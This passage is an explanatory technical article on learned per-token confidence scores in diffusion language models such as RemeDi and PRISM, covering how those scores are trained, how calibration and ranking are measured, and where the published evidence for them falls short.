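# Learned per-token confidence scores in diffusion language models, and how far they can be trusted

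## How diffusion language models write, and how a confidence score is judged

A diffusion language model writes text by starting from noise and cleaning it up over many steps. Most chatbots instead use autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. A diffusion model works on a whole passage, or a long block of one, and can fill in many positions at once. In the most common kind, the masked diffusion language model, the noise consists of masks, which are empty placeholders. Every position starts as a mask, and the model replaces masks with tokens until none remain.

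The main selling point of diffusion language models is speed. Inception, a company in Redwood City, California, released Mercury 3 in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at four to eight times their speed. Early customers use it for voice and chat support, live tutoring and web navigation. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced Google's model of that name in June. Anyone can download it. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists Gemini Diffusion, LLaDA, Seed Diffusion and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion as other models in the field. DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block from random tokens rather than masks, so it is not strictly a masked model, and it can change any token in the block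 until the block is finished and frozen. Much of the research on confidence uses two smaller open models from 2025, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, both masked.

The model gives each predicted token a number for how strongly it favors that token. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the decoding program of a masked diffusion model uses this number to choose which tokens to keep at the current step, and that the number should also indicate whether the finished text is likely to be right. If the number is misleadingly high, a bad token stays in the text and looks trustworthy. The DiffusionGemma report mentions a tool for drafting radiology reports. If such a tool showed these scores, a radiologist who saw one word marked 0.55 and all the others marked 0.99 would presumably check that word and skim the rest.

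### Training on hidden words

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA from scratch, and their recipe is the standard one. The training program takes a piece of real text and draws a number t at random between 0 and 1. It then masks each token independently with probability t. With t at 0.25 about a quarter of the text disappears; with t at 0.9 hardly anything remains. The network reads what is left, on both sides of every gap, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary at each masked position. The training program adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

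$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{1}{p(w_i\mid\text{visible text})}$$

Here the sum covers only M, the set of masked positions; w_i is the token that originally stood at position i, and p is the probability the network gave to that token. The training program averages the result over many texts and many values of t. If the hidden token was "used" and the network gave it a probability of 0.7, the penalty at that position is 0.36 before weighting; at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. The factor 1/t compensates for the small number of masked positions in a lightly masked text. The loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which is why Nie and colleagues regard it as a principled way to train a generator and more than a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. They trained with this loss on 2.3 trillion tokens, then trained further on 4.5 million pairs of prompts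 and responses, where they masked tokens only in the response.

Two features of this training recipe matter for confidence scores. First, visible tokens, the ones the model reads as context, add nothing to the loss, so training never shapes what the network outputs at those positions. Second, the visible tokens in training all come from real text, so the network learns to treat any visible token as correct. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this assumption problematic in *Don't Settle Too Early*, because the visible tokens during generation are the model's own guesses.

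### Four steps and one mistake

To generate text, the decoding program gives the network a prompt followed by a sequence of masked positions. The network predicts a token for every masked position in a single pass. The program keeps some of the predictions, leaves the other positions masked, and runs the network again on the partly filled text.

In theory, the program should choose at random which predictions to keep, because the masking in training was random. Nie and colleagues note this but follow the usual practice of keeping the predictions with the highest token probability, because it gives better results. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common rules. One unmasks a fixed number of positions per step, choosing those where the top token has the highest probability. The other, Fast-dLLM,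 unmasks every position where the top token's probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, or the single best position if none does. Most systems also generate text in blocks, often of 32 tokens, from left to right, because confidence-ordered unmasking gets worse when the block is long.

Suppose the prompt is "Tom had ten apples and baked six of them into pies. What became of the six?" and the program unmasks two positions per step. The sentence and its probabilities are invented, but the error in it is real.

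| Step | Text after the step | Tokens just fixed, with their probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ | |
| 1 | \_\_ apples were \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ | apples 0.95, were 0.90 |
| 2 | Six apples were left \_\_ \_\_ \_\_ | Six 0.93, left 0.61 |
| 3 | Six apples were left for the \_\_ | for 0.88, the 0.94 |
| 4 | Six apples were left for the pies | pies 0.97 |

At step 2, "left" is a reasonable guess, because it is common in word problems about apples and nothing to the right of the gap contradicts it yet. By step 4 it is wrong, because the six apples went into the pies. If the program masked the fourth position again, the network would have "for the pies" as context on the right and would probably rank "used" first. But the standard loop fills only masked positions, so "left" stays, and it was already part of the context when the network predicted the last three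 words.

Huang and colleagues show this mistake in a model of theirs that can change words it has already written. The model wrote "left", which produced the phrase "left for the pies", and later changed "left" to "used".

Unmasking several tokens in the same step can also cause early errors. The network predicts each position separately, so two tokens fixed in the same step may each be sensible but not go together. *Multi-Token Residual Prediction* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason quality falls when a program unmasks more tokens per step.

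A standard masked diffusion model has no mechanism for revising a token once it is unmasked, according to Frković and colleagues. They trace this to the training process, in which tokens turn into masks and never into other tokens. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the correction of early mistakes among the attractions of the whole diffusion approach, but this does not hold for standard masked models.

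### Turning a token back into a blank

The obvious repair is to remask, which means turning a token already written back into a mask so that the network can predict it again with more context. Nie and colleagues use "low-confidence remasking" differently, to mean discarding a prediction that was only just made. As *MDPO* (2025) observes, LLaDA's procedure only scores positions that were masked before the step, so it would never remask "left".

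Real remasking requires a way to pick the tokens to remove. Random choice works but needs many extra steps to hit the right ones. Several methods use the model's token probabilities, but these are a problem at visible positions, because the network's output there is untrained and the token itself is in the input. WINO, one of three methods that Frković and colleagues re-tested, avoids this problem by attaching a second, masked copy of the current block. Each mask in the copy has the same position in the sentence as the original token but cannot read that token directly, so the network's prediction there is approximately what it would predict if the token were missing. WINO remasks the token if this prediction gives it a low probability. Saber, another of the three, uses the ordinary output at visible positions and remasks the tokens whose probability has dropped the most since the previous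 step.

All of this still relies on token probability, which is one entry in a distribution over the whole vocabulary. The entries add up to 1, so a higher probability for one word leaves less for the others. If "used" and "baked" would both be acceptable, each may get 0.45, which can look like doubt about whether the word is right.

A learned score is a separate number for each position, produced by parts of the network trained to judge tokens. It doesn't depend on comparing candidate words, and it can cover visible tokens as well as masked ones. RemeDi, which Huang and colleagues built on LLaDA, has a second stack of network layers that produces this score. At every step, its decoding program keeps the highest-scoring positions and masks the others, including positions it filled earlier. People call both kinds of number "confidence", but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

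### What makes a token good

Whether a confidence score is accurate depends on what it is meant to predict. Researchers judge tokens by at least four standards, and the same token can meet one standard but fail another.

One way to judge a token is to check whether it matches a reference text. The training loss rewards such matches, and the test is easy to apply because any text supplies the right answers. But it accepts only the reference's wording. If the reference reads "Six apples went into the pies", then "were" counts as an error in "Six apples were used for the pies", even though nothing is wrong with that sentence.

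WINO tests roughly whether a token fits the words around it. In the answer "Five apples were used for the pies", "Five" fits its neighbors, and only the prompt shows that it is false. If an error comes early in a longer text and the rest follows from it, the whole text can be wrong even though every token fits. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) draws on earlier work to suggest that token probability in diffusion models mostly reflects this kind of internal consistency.

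A token can also be judged by whether it belongs to a correct answer. Someone has to grade the finished text, and every token then gets the same grade, so "pies" is marked wrong along with "Five". *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network of about 0.3 million parameters this way, rewarding it only for correct final answers and leaving the diffusion model itself unchanged. It contrasts this with the usual supervised methods, which learn to detect token errors. A chain of reasoning can also contain an error and still reach the right number, in which case the wrong token is graded as correct.

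The last standard is whether a token is ready to be fixed at the current step. *CAI-DLLM* (Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos, 2026) measured this on 1,319 grade-school math problems with LLaDA-8B, counting a token as stable once the model's top prediction for its position had stayed the same for three steps in a row. Positions with a token probability above 0.50 at the first step became stable after about 5 steps, while those below 0.25 took 30 to 50. This result is useful for saving computation, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a small trained network that makes the same sort of decision. It picks the positions to unmask using only the token probabilities, with no information about which words are involved.

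A learned score will tend to estimate whichever of these its training labels express, whatever name its designers give it.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it agrees with how often things turn out right: of all the tokens scored 0.8, eight in ten should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N predictions into M groups, or bins, by their score, and computes

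$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in bin B_m and conf is their average score. Zero is best.

How well a score ranks correct items above incorrect ones is measured separately, by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly picked correct item has a higher score than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026).

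Ten answers are enough to show how far these can diverge. Five are right and five are wrong.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers 0.99, wrong answers 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| The same, but one wrong answer at 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.487 | 0.483 |
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the top row, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so all 25 pairs are in the correct order. But the average score is 0.985 and only half the answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.485 when all ten answers fall in one bin, as they would with the common choices of 10 or 15 equal bins. Bins fine enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99 would give 0.495. The middle row moves one wrong answer to the top of the list, which puts a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order but hardly changes ECE. In the bottom row, the score matches the success rate exactly but doesn't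 help in choosing between answers.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it is meant to reward both qualities. In this example, the constant gets a better (lower) Brier score than the perfect ranking, even though it is useless for separating right tokens from wrong ones.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Anyone with some graded examples can rescale the scores in the top row so that 0.98 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 1, which brings the ECE to zero and keeps the order intact. But no rescaling can rank ten identical scores.

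*Know When You're Wrong* reports that confidence scores in several autoregressive models had high ECE but still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Yadav and colleagues trained a detector to notice typing errors in the prompt. Its score had the best calibration of all those they compared, but ranked answers at close to chance. *CALIBER* (2026) accordingly reports ECE, Brier and AUROC together.

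Which quality matters depends on how the score is used. A program that unmasks the two most confident positions at each step only needs the scores to rank positions correctly. A program that unmasks every position scoring above 0.9 also depends on how often tokens with a given score are correct, as does a reader who treats the score as a probability.

Benchmarks grade whole answers while the model scores tokens, so evaluators have to combine the token scores into one score per answer. Jiang and Park take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each recorded at the step when the program unmasked the token, as do Yadav and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues say that the least certain token strongly affects this average. This is true of short answers, where two tokens at 1.0 and one at 0.1 give 0.46. In a text of 100 tokens, though, one token at 0.1 and 99 at 1.0 give 0.98, so the average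 barely reflects the doubtful token. Jiang and Park compute ECE twice, over everything the model wrote and over the final answer alone, and they warn that a low ECE for the full text does not mean that every sentence in it is correct.

The program records a token's probability at the step when it ranked among the highest still available. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect, which should push the recorded numbers up. The program does not update these numbers later. In the apple sentence, the recorded number for "left" is the 0.61 from step 2, before "for the pies" existed.

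## What each training method teaches the score to estimate

To decide which visible tokens to remask, a program needs a score for each of them, and the scores that take the least compute are numbers the model has already computed. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reuses the probability the model gave each token when the program last unmasked it. The paper's method, ReMDM-conf, picks tokens to remask at random and gives a token with stored probability ψ a weight of exp(−ψ). In the apple sentence, "left" has a stored probability of 0.61 and the other six words have 0.88 to 0.97, so "left" gets 19% of the total weight and each of the others gets 13% or 14%. The rule can't be much more selective than this, because ψ lies between 0 and 1, and a token stored at 0 has only 2.7 times the weight of a token stored at 1.

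The stored probability also goes out of date. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model fills in two words at once and writes "She sell", a mixture of "They sell" and "She sells". The stored probabilities of both words stay the same after the clash appears. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with Sudoku, where the stored probability of a digit reflects an earlier state of the board.

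P2-Self, a method from *Path Planning for Diffusion Language Model Sampling* (Peng, Bezemek and colleagues, 2025), avoids stale scores by running the network on the current text and taking its probabilities at every position, visible or masked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs at visible positions are untrained, but were somewhat surprised to find them still informative enough to guide rewriting. Kim and colleagues object that the score has no defined meaning at a visible position. Both can be right, since a score can help pick out bad tokens without being the probability of anything.

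As Shibaev and colleagues describe it, P2-Self scores a position by the probability of the token the network would write there now, even if a different token already stands there. Suppose the text contains "left", but the network now gives "used" a probability of 0.90 at that position. The position scores 0.90, so the program keeps "left". Shibaev and colleagues' own version, P2′, uses the probability of the token already in the text instead.

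### Earlier trained judges

In *Improved Masked Image Generation with Token-Critic* (2022), Lezama, Chang and colleagues used a generator that builds images from a grid of tokens. They masked part of a real image, let the generator fill the gaps, and trained a separate transformer, Token-Critic, to tell which tokens came from the original. *Masked Generative Modeling with Enhanced Sampling Scheme* (2023) gives the labels as 1 for real tokens and 0 for generated ones.

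These labels record where a token came from, not whether it is correct. If the generator restores the original token exactly, the label is still 0. If the generator were perfect and filled in half of every image, its tokens would be indistinguishable from the real ones, and the best possible critic would give every token 0.5.

*Informed Correctors for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the log of the token's own probability, given all the other tokens, as its target. The paper also tests a margin, which subtracts the log-probability of the best alternative, and finds that it consistently works better. An ordinary network can produce these numbers only if the token is masked first, which takes one pass per position. To avoid this, the paper uses a hollow transformer. One half processes the text from left to right and the other from right to left, and each stops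 just short of the position being scored, so the output there depends on every token except the one at that position. Developers have to train this new architecture separately, and it sometimes predicts masked tokens less well than a standard one.

Peng and colleagues also trained a planner for P2. They labeled each token the model sampled 1 if it matched the original text and 0 otherwise. The planner judges a complete draft, in which the model has filled all the remaining masks in one pass. Kim and colleagues object that such a draft can be far from real text, because the model predicts each position separately.

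### RemeDi's labels

RemeDi's score comes from a stack of four transformer blocks that runs beside the 32 blocks of LLaDA-8B. Connections at LLaDA's blocks 1, 11, 21 and 31 carry features both ways between the two stacks. Huang and colleagues gave the new stack random starting weights, but started the connections that feed into LLaDA at zero so that its token predictions were unchanged when training began. The whole model has 8.9 billion parameters.

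In the supervised stage, the training program masks each token with probability t, as in standard training. It then replaces a share of the remaining tokens, equal to 0.4·t(1 − t), with random words to imitate mistakes. This share peaks at 10% when t is 0.5. At that peak, a block of 32 tokens would contain about 16 masks, one or two wrong words and 14 originals. Wrong words are always rarer than masks under this schedule. Huang and colleagues require this because the number of masks has to fall at every generation step, and remasking many errors at once would make it rise.

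Original tokens get the label 1 and random replacements get 0. At a masked position there is no token to judge yet, so the label is the probability that the network currently gives to the true word. The program treats this label as a fixed number, which prevents training from changing the token probabilities just to make the label easier to match. The loss at each position is the binary cross-entropy:

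$$y\,\log\frac{1}{\sigma(h)}+(1-y)\,\log\frac{1}{1-\sigma(h)}$$

Here y is the label, h is the raw score, which can be any real number, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps h to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a thousand training positions look identical to the network and their labels average 0.3. The total loss over those positions is lowest when σ(h) is 0.3, and the same holds for any other average. A score trained with this loss therefore estimates the average label over positions that look identical to the network.

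At masked positions the answer is slightly odd. Say three words are possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these match how often each one is the true word. (This example is an idealized calculation and does not come from Huang and colleagues.) The label is 0.6 in 60% of cases, 0.3 in 30% and 0.1 in 10%, so the average is

$$0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46.$$

The 0.46 is the chance of being right if the program draws a word at random according to the network's probabilities, while the top word is right 60% of the time. That interpretation of the score holds even when the network's probabilities are inaccurate. However, Huang and colleagues always took the top word in their evaluations, and a perfectly trained score would be too low for that word.

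It could also rank positions in the wrong order. If another masked position has only two possible words, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, its average label is about 0.51. It would then rank above the position at 0.46, although its top word is right less often (55% against 60%).

### What reinforcement learning leaves open

After the supervised stage, Huang and colleagues trained RemeDi further with reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, and each receives a reward. Math answers are rewarded for being correct, code answers for the share of tests they pass, and open-ended answers according to a grade from a separate model. Training then makes the choices in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

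These choices include which positions to leave unmasked at each step. During this stage the program draws positions one at a time, without repeats, with chances proportional to exp(h). The probability of drawing the positions u₁ to u_K in that order is

$$\pi(u_1,\dots,u_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(h_{u_k})}{\sum_{j\notin\{u_1,\dots,u_{k-1}\}}\exp(h_j)}$$

Adding the same constant c to every score multiplies each exp(h) by exp(c). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the policy does not change.

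For example, if three positions have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their chances of being drawn first are 84%, 11% and 4%. The sigmoid converts these scores to 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. If training adds 3 to each score, the chances don't change, but the sigmoid values rise to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.88. A user who took the sigmoid values for probabilities would think that a doubtful token had become safe.

Training on the reward can teach the model which positions should come before others, and by how much, but it cannot set the absolute level of the scores. A constant added to every score could even differ between steps, because the program compares scores only within a step. Some versions of this training penalize the policy for drifting from an earlier one, but that wouldn't set the level either, since the penalty depends only on the probabilities of choices.

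RemeDi's scores may not have shifted far in practice, because the supervised stage had already set their level and the reinforcement stage lasted only 100 training steps. A shift would not affect decoding, which only ranks the scores, but it would matter to anyone who wants to apply a fixed threshold or show the scores to a reader. ReMaRL draws positions by the same kind of rule as RemeDi, so its scores have no fixed level either.

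### PRISM's target

Kim and colleagues released their method, PRISM, in October 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. It adds less to the model than RemeDi does. For a text model with 170 million parameters, they added an output head with about 7 million. For LLaDA-8B, they froze the original weights and trained about 250 million new ones, in the head and in small adjustments to the attention layers. A single pass produces both the token probabilities and the scores. The program uses the scores for visible tokens and chooses which masks to fill by one of the usual rules.

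A training example takes four steps to make:

1. Take a real text x and mask part of it, which gives z.
2. Choose a masked position i, draw a token for it from the network's probabilities, and write it into the text. The result is y.
3. Set the label to 1 if the new token matches the original at that position, and to 0 if it doesn't.
4. Show the network y and train its score at position i, written gⁱ(y), to predict the label.

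As a formula, with BCE for the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(\mathbf{1}[x^i=y^i],\;g^i(y)\big)\Big]$$

Kim and colleagues prove that this loss has a single best solution:

$$g^i_\star(y)=p\big(x^i=y^i\mid y\oplus m_i\big)$$

y ⊕ m_i is the text y with position i masked, so the ideal score is the probability of the token at position i given the rest of the text.

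The apple sentence illustrates the proof. Take all the training examples in which the network reads "Six apples were left for the pies" and has to score "left". Before the program wrote that word, each of these texts read "Six apples were \_\_ for the pies". Suppose the original word was "left" in 1% of them and usually "used" or "baked". The program drew "left" using only the masked text, so the draw carries no further information about the original word. The label is therefore 1 in 1% of these examples, and the average label is 0.01. The loss is lowest when the score equals this average, which is also the probability of "left" given the other words.

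This argument holds even if the network's own probabilities are inaccurate. They affect how often a given example comes up, but the labels come from real text. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the obvious alternative of masking each token in turn and training the score to copy the probability the network then gives it. That would carry the network's errors into the score and require one pass through the network for every token.

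The proof determines the score only for tokens that the program sometimes writes, which leaves a gap in practice. When Kim and colleagues trained PRISM on LLaDA, they always filled in the network's top choice, so no other token received a label. In a separate test on general web text, sampling from a wider range of tokens gave better results. They attribute this to training on tokens that are plausible but imperfect.

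PRISM's score is a separate output with its own training, but its ideal value is the probability that an accurate model would assign to the token if it were masked. This score, too, is therefore lower when several words, such as "used" and "baked", are acceptable in the same position. The calibration curve that Kim and colleagues publish compares the score with the network's own estimate of this probability.

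Kim and colleagues discuss a similar case. In "I \_\_ to school", the word "school" is fine but may score low, because many other words could stand there. They argue that remasking it cannot hurt, since the model will choose another reasonable word. But Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *NAVIRA* that low scores also fall on rare words and on words specific to the context, so a program that always remasks the lowest scores will keep removing valid words and make the text less varied. Kim and colleagues concede in an appendix that remasking such tokens can be harmful, which seems the better view, at least where the unusual word carries the information, such as a name or a figure.

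### One token, several scores

The labels matter most for a token that is unusual but possible. Suppose a visible token has a probability of 0.05 given the rest of the text, the vocabulary contains 100,000 words, and training replaces 10% of visible tokens with other words, all equally likely. The calculations below assume a perfectly trained network and do not appear in the published papers.

PRISM's target is 0.05 by definition. For RemeDi, there are two ways the token could have got there. It may be an original that survived, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Or it may have replaced some other original, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 / 99,999, or about 0.00000095. The average label is

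$$\frac{0.045}{0.045+0.00000095}\approx 0.99998.$$

The score is this high because a word picked at random from the whole vocabulary hardly ever makes sense in context, so a word that makes even a little sense is almost certainly an original. RemeDi's label records whether a word was swapped for a random one, and 0.99998 is the correct estimate of that label.

On the scale of the raw score h, RemeDi's ideal value is PRISM's plus a constant, which is 13.7 in this example, so both methods would rank visible tokens in the same order. But RemeDi also ranks visible tokens against masked positions, whose labels don't include this constant. A visible token would need a probability of about one in a million to rank below the masked position at 0.46.

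RemeDi does remask visible tokens, often several in a block of 32, so the trained network must differ noticeably from this ideal. There are several likely reasons. A network with limited training cannot reliably distinguish 0.99998 from 0.9999999. The model's own mistakes tend to cluster and make the surrounding text less like the training data. The reinforcement stage can also shift scores at visible positions relative to those at masked ones.

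PURL, the November 2026 method in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues), trains an edit score to find more realistic mistakes. It replaces some visible tokens with words drawn from the network's own predictions, always different from the true word, so what the score estimates now depends on the alternatives to the true word.

A visible token with a probability of 0.05 is probably a mistake if a single other token has the remaining 0.95. If nineteen other tokens have 0.05 each, the visible token is as good as any of them.

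| Ideal score | One rival at 0.95 | Nineteen rivals at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| RemeDi | 0.99998 | 0.99998 |
| PRISM | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PURL, as the chance that the token is original | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| PRISM variant with entropy | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Zhao and colleagues' margin | −2.9 | 0 |

The PURL row again assumes that the program replaces 10% of visible tokens, and that the replacements follow the probabilities of the words given the rest of the text. The figures are only a rough guide, because PURL actually takes these probabilities while the true word is still visible and leaves out unlikely words. With one rival, the program writes this token whenever it replaces that rival, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The probability of a surviving original is 0.045, so 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.32 of such tokens are originals. With nineteen rivals, the replacements are spread over many words,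 so the probability that a replacement produces this token is only 0.005, and the share of originals is 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.90.

PURL's edit score can overstate the probability that a token is wrong, because the training program can multiply the loss on wrong tokens by a weight greater than 1 so that the network misses fewer of them. With a weight of 5, a perfectly trained network would give an edit score of 0.36 to a token with a 10% chance of being wrong.

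Kim and colleagues' entropy variant multiplies the token's probability by exp(entropy), where entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over different words. If twenty words are equally likely, this factor is 20, which raises the token's score from 0.05 to 1. If the token has probability 0.05 and one other word has 0.95, the factor is only 1.2 and the score is about 0.06. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but it distinguishes a likely mistake from a choice among many plausible words. The model must learn the full distribution over words at every visible position, which on web text took Kim and colleagues about twice as much training as learning a single score. Zhao and colleagues' margin had already distinguished the two cases in 2024, but it requires the hollow architecture.

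### Filling several tokens at once

The proof for PRISM assumes that the training program fills in one token at a time. To get more labels out of each text, Kim and colleagues fill in several. They used 4 for Sudoku, 32 for the web-text model and 8 for LLaDA. A second proposition covers this case. If S is the set of positions that the program filled together, the ideal score becomes

$$g^i_\star(y)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\,p(x^i=y^i\mid y\oplus m_S)\,\big]$$

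This is the probability of the token when every position in S is masked, averaged over the sets S that could have led to the text y. The average is needed because y doesn't show which tokens the program has just filled in. Each set's weight depends on the rule for choosing positions and on the network's own predictions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and argue that the average still captures the intended notion of quality.

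Made-up numbers, again for an ideal network, can show how far the average can move. In "Six apples were left for the pies", suppose the program fills two positions at a time, "left" and one of the other six words. If the other masked word is "pies", "left" is quite likely, with a probability of 0.30, because people leave apples for the kids or for the next day. If the other masked word is any of the remaining five, "pies" is visible and "left" has a probability of only 0.01.

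With one token at a time, the target for "left" is 0.01. With two, a plain average over the six partners would give 0.06. But the program is thirty times as likely to write "left" when "pies" is masked too, so most of the training examples with this sentence arise that way. If the network's probabilities are accurate, each case counts in proportion to the probability of "left" in it, and the target is

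$$\frac{0.30^2+5\times 0.01^2}{0.30+5\times 0.01}\approx 0.26.$$

The wrong word now scores 26 times as high as before because of how the words are labeled. If the original text was "Six apples were left for the kids", then "left" matches it and gets a 1, while "pies" gets a 0. The mistake is in the combination of words, but only words that differ from the original are marked wrong.

This is a seven-word sentence in which the two words depend heavily on each other. In a web text of 1,024 tokens, most of the 32 positions that the program fills together will depend little on one another, so the effect is presumably smaller. But Kim and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, keeping the total number of labels the same, and found that smaller groups led to better text. Their explanation is that filling many positions at once produces corrupted texts of a kind that seldom occurs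 during generation, which leaves the score poorly calibrated. The shift in the target may also contribute.

### Mistakes that support each other

Even a perfect version of PRISM's score, trained one token at a time, would miss some errors completely, because the score for each token takes the rest of the text as given. Suppose a set of worked solutions all multiply 12 by 7 and write the result on two consecutive lines. In 999 out of 1,000 solutions the number is 84 both times, and in one it is 74 both times. When either 74 is masked, the other is still visible, and every solution with a 74 in one place has a 74 in the other. Each 74 therefore gets a score of 1.0, even though only one solution in 1,000 contains this mistake. Masking both numbers at once would expose it.

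Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot fully capture global errors such as faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, a program has to read musical notes from a string. Some notes have two characters, such as "o|", but LLaDA's program reads the string one character at a time, so it can never recognize them. PRISM left the program unchanged. The faulty line is normal Python and fits the lines below it, and a repair would have to change how the program splits the string.

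RemeDi and PURL create their supervised labels by inserting scattered wrong words into otherwise correct text, so the network rarely trains on mistakes that later lines build on. A reward for the final answer does reflect these mistakes, but RemeDi's reinforcement learning gives every choice in the answer the same credit or blame.

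## Inspecting learned scores during generation

The formulas describe the scores of a perfectly trained network. Real networks are imperfect, so researchers have examined their scores during generation. Huang and colleagues did this for RemeDi and call its learned score "a reliable signal of per-token quality during generation". Their main evidence is a figure showing passages from three answers, each at several steps. One answers a grade-school math problem about sofas and chairs, and the other two answer open-ended questions.

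Each token in the figure has a green background, which is darker for a higher raw score h. Visible tokens are generally darker than masked positions, as expected from RemeDi's training labels. The exceptions are visible tokens that the program is about to remask. In an answer about the area of a 20-sided die, the model writes "Let's say" and later changes it to "Let's assume". In an answer about whether a boy and a girl can be just friends, it changes "attraction in romantic situations" to "attraction towards romantic relationships". Huang and colleagues point out that "say" and "in" were already fairly pale when the model first wrote them, and suggest that it was unsure of them from the start.

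The program chooses which tokens to remask by their scores, so a token's low score at the step when it is remasked is expected. The low score that "say" received when it was first written is more interesting, but it may not be unusual. When the program writes a token, the network has only processed a mask at that position, and masked positions generally score lower. Most newly written words may therefore start with low scores, including the ones that stay. Showing that a low first score predicts remasking would require comparing "say" with other newly written words and counting how many of the low-scoring ones stay. Huang and colleagues do not report such a count.

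"Let's say" and "attraction in romantic situations" also had no obvious fault. But at step 411 in the figure, the passage about the die gives a side length of 2 cm and an apothem (the distance from the center of a face to the middle of an edge) of 0.5 cm. An equilateral triangle with 2 cm sides has an apothem of about 0.58 cm, so if these numbers describe a face of the die, one of them is wrong. Huang and colleagues discuss the score of "say" but not the score of "0.5".

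Some of the other examples show real corrections. In a problem about remainders, the model wrote the result 0 when it was predicting a division sign. The operator turned out to be "mod", which gives the remainder, and the model changed the 0 to 5. These examples show that RemeDi can catch errors, but not how many it misses or how often it remasks a good word.

Huang and colleagues published RemeDi at ICLR in 2026. Their 2025 preprint gives no ECE or AUROC for the score. The analysis on their conference slides covers how often tokens are remasked and the kinds of edits made, but also includes no measure of calibration.

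### Remasking counts on math problems

Huang and colleagues also counted how many tokens RemeDi remasks in each 32-token block on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels.

| Level | Remasked tokens per block (mean ± spread) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.13 ± 9.54 | 86.04% |
| 2 | 8.91 ± 7.29 | 80.21% |
| 3 | 10.13 ± 8.64 | 64.48% |
| 4 | 13.91 ± 11.44 | 50.00% |
| 5 | 13.95 ± 11.12 | 19.25% |

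They take this to mean that harder problems need more revision. The averages fit that reading, but the spreads are about as large as the means. If the counts followed bell curves with these means and spreads, a random level 5 block would contain more remasked tokens than a random level 1 block about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. (Real counts can't go below zero, so this is only approximate.)

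The last two rows suggest that the count is a poor warning sign, because accuracy falls from 50% to 19% between levels 4 and 5 while the number of remasked tokens stays the same. The table also groups problems by difficulty, not by whether the answers were correct, so RemeDi might remask just as many tokens in its correct level 5 answers as in its incorrect ones. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within each level would be a better test of the score, and Huang and colleagues presumably had the data for it.

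The count also depends on the scores of other positions, because RemeDi's program has no fixed cutoff. In the evaluations, the number of visible tokens grows by one per step, so at step 20 of a block the program keeps the 20 highest-scoring positions out of 32. These are usually the 19 tokens already visible and one new one. But if two masked positions score higher than the lowest-scoring visible token, the program fills both and remasks that token. This can happen even if the token's own score hasn't dropped, because the words around it may have become easier to predict.

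This might help explain why Huang and colleagues found that RemeDi remasks most often in code, less often in math and least often in general text. They attribute the order to the strict syntax of code and the formal structure of math. Code also contains many tokens that are easy to predict once the surrounding text is filled in, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, and these could displace lower-scoring visible tokens from the top positions.

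### Remasking to make room

A block has a fixed number of positions. If the model needs to insert a word between two others, it has to move one of them, and the only way to do that is to remask it and write it again elsewhere. Huang and colleagues give several examples in which RemeDi remasks a token for reasons of space:

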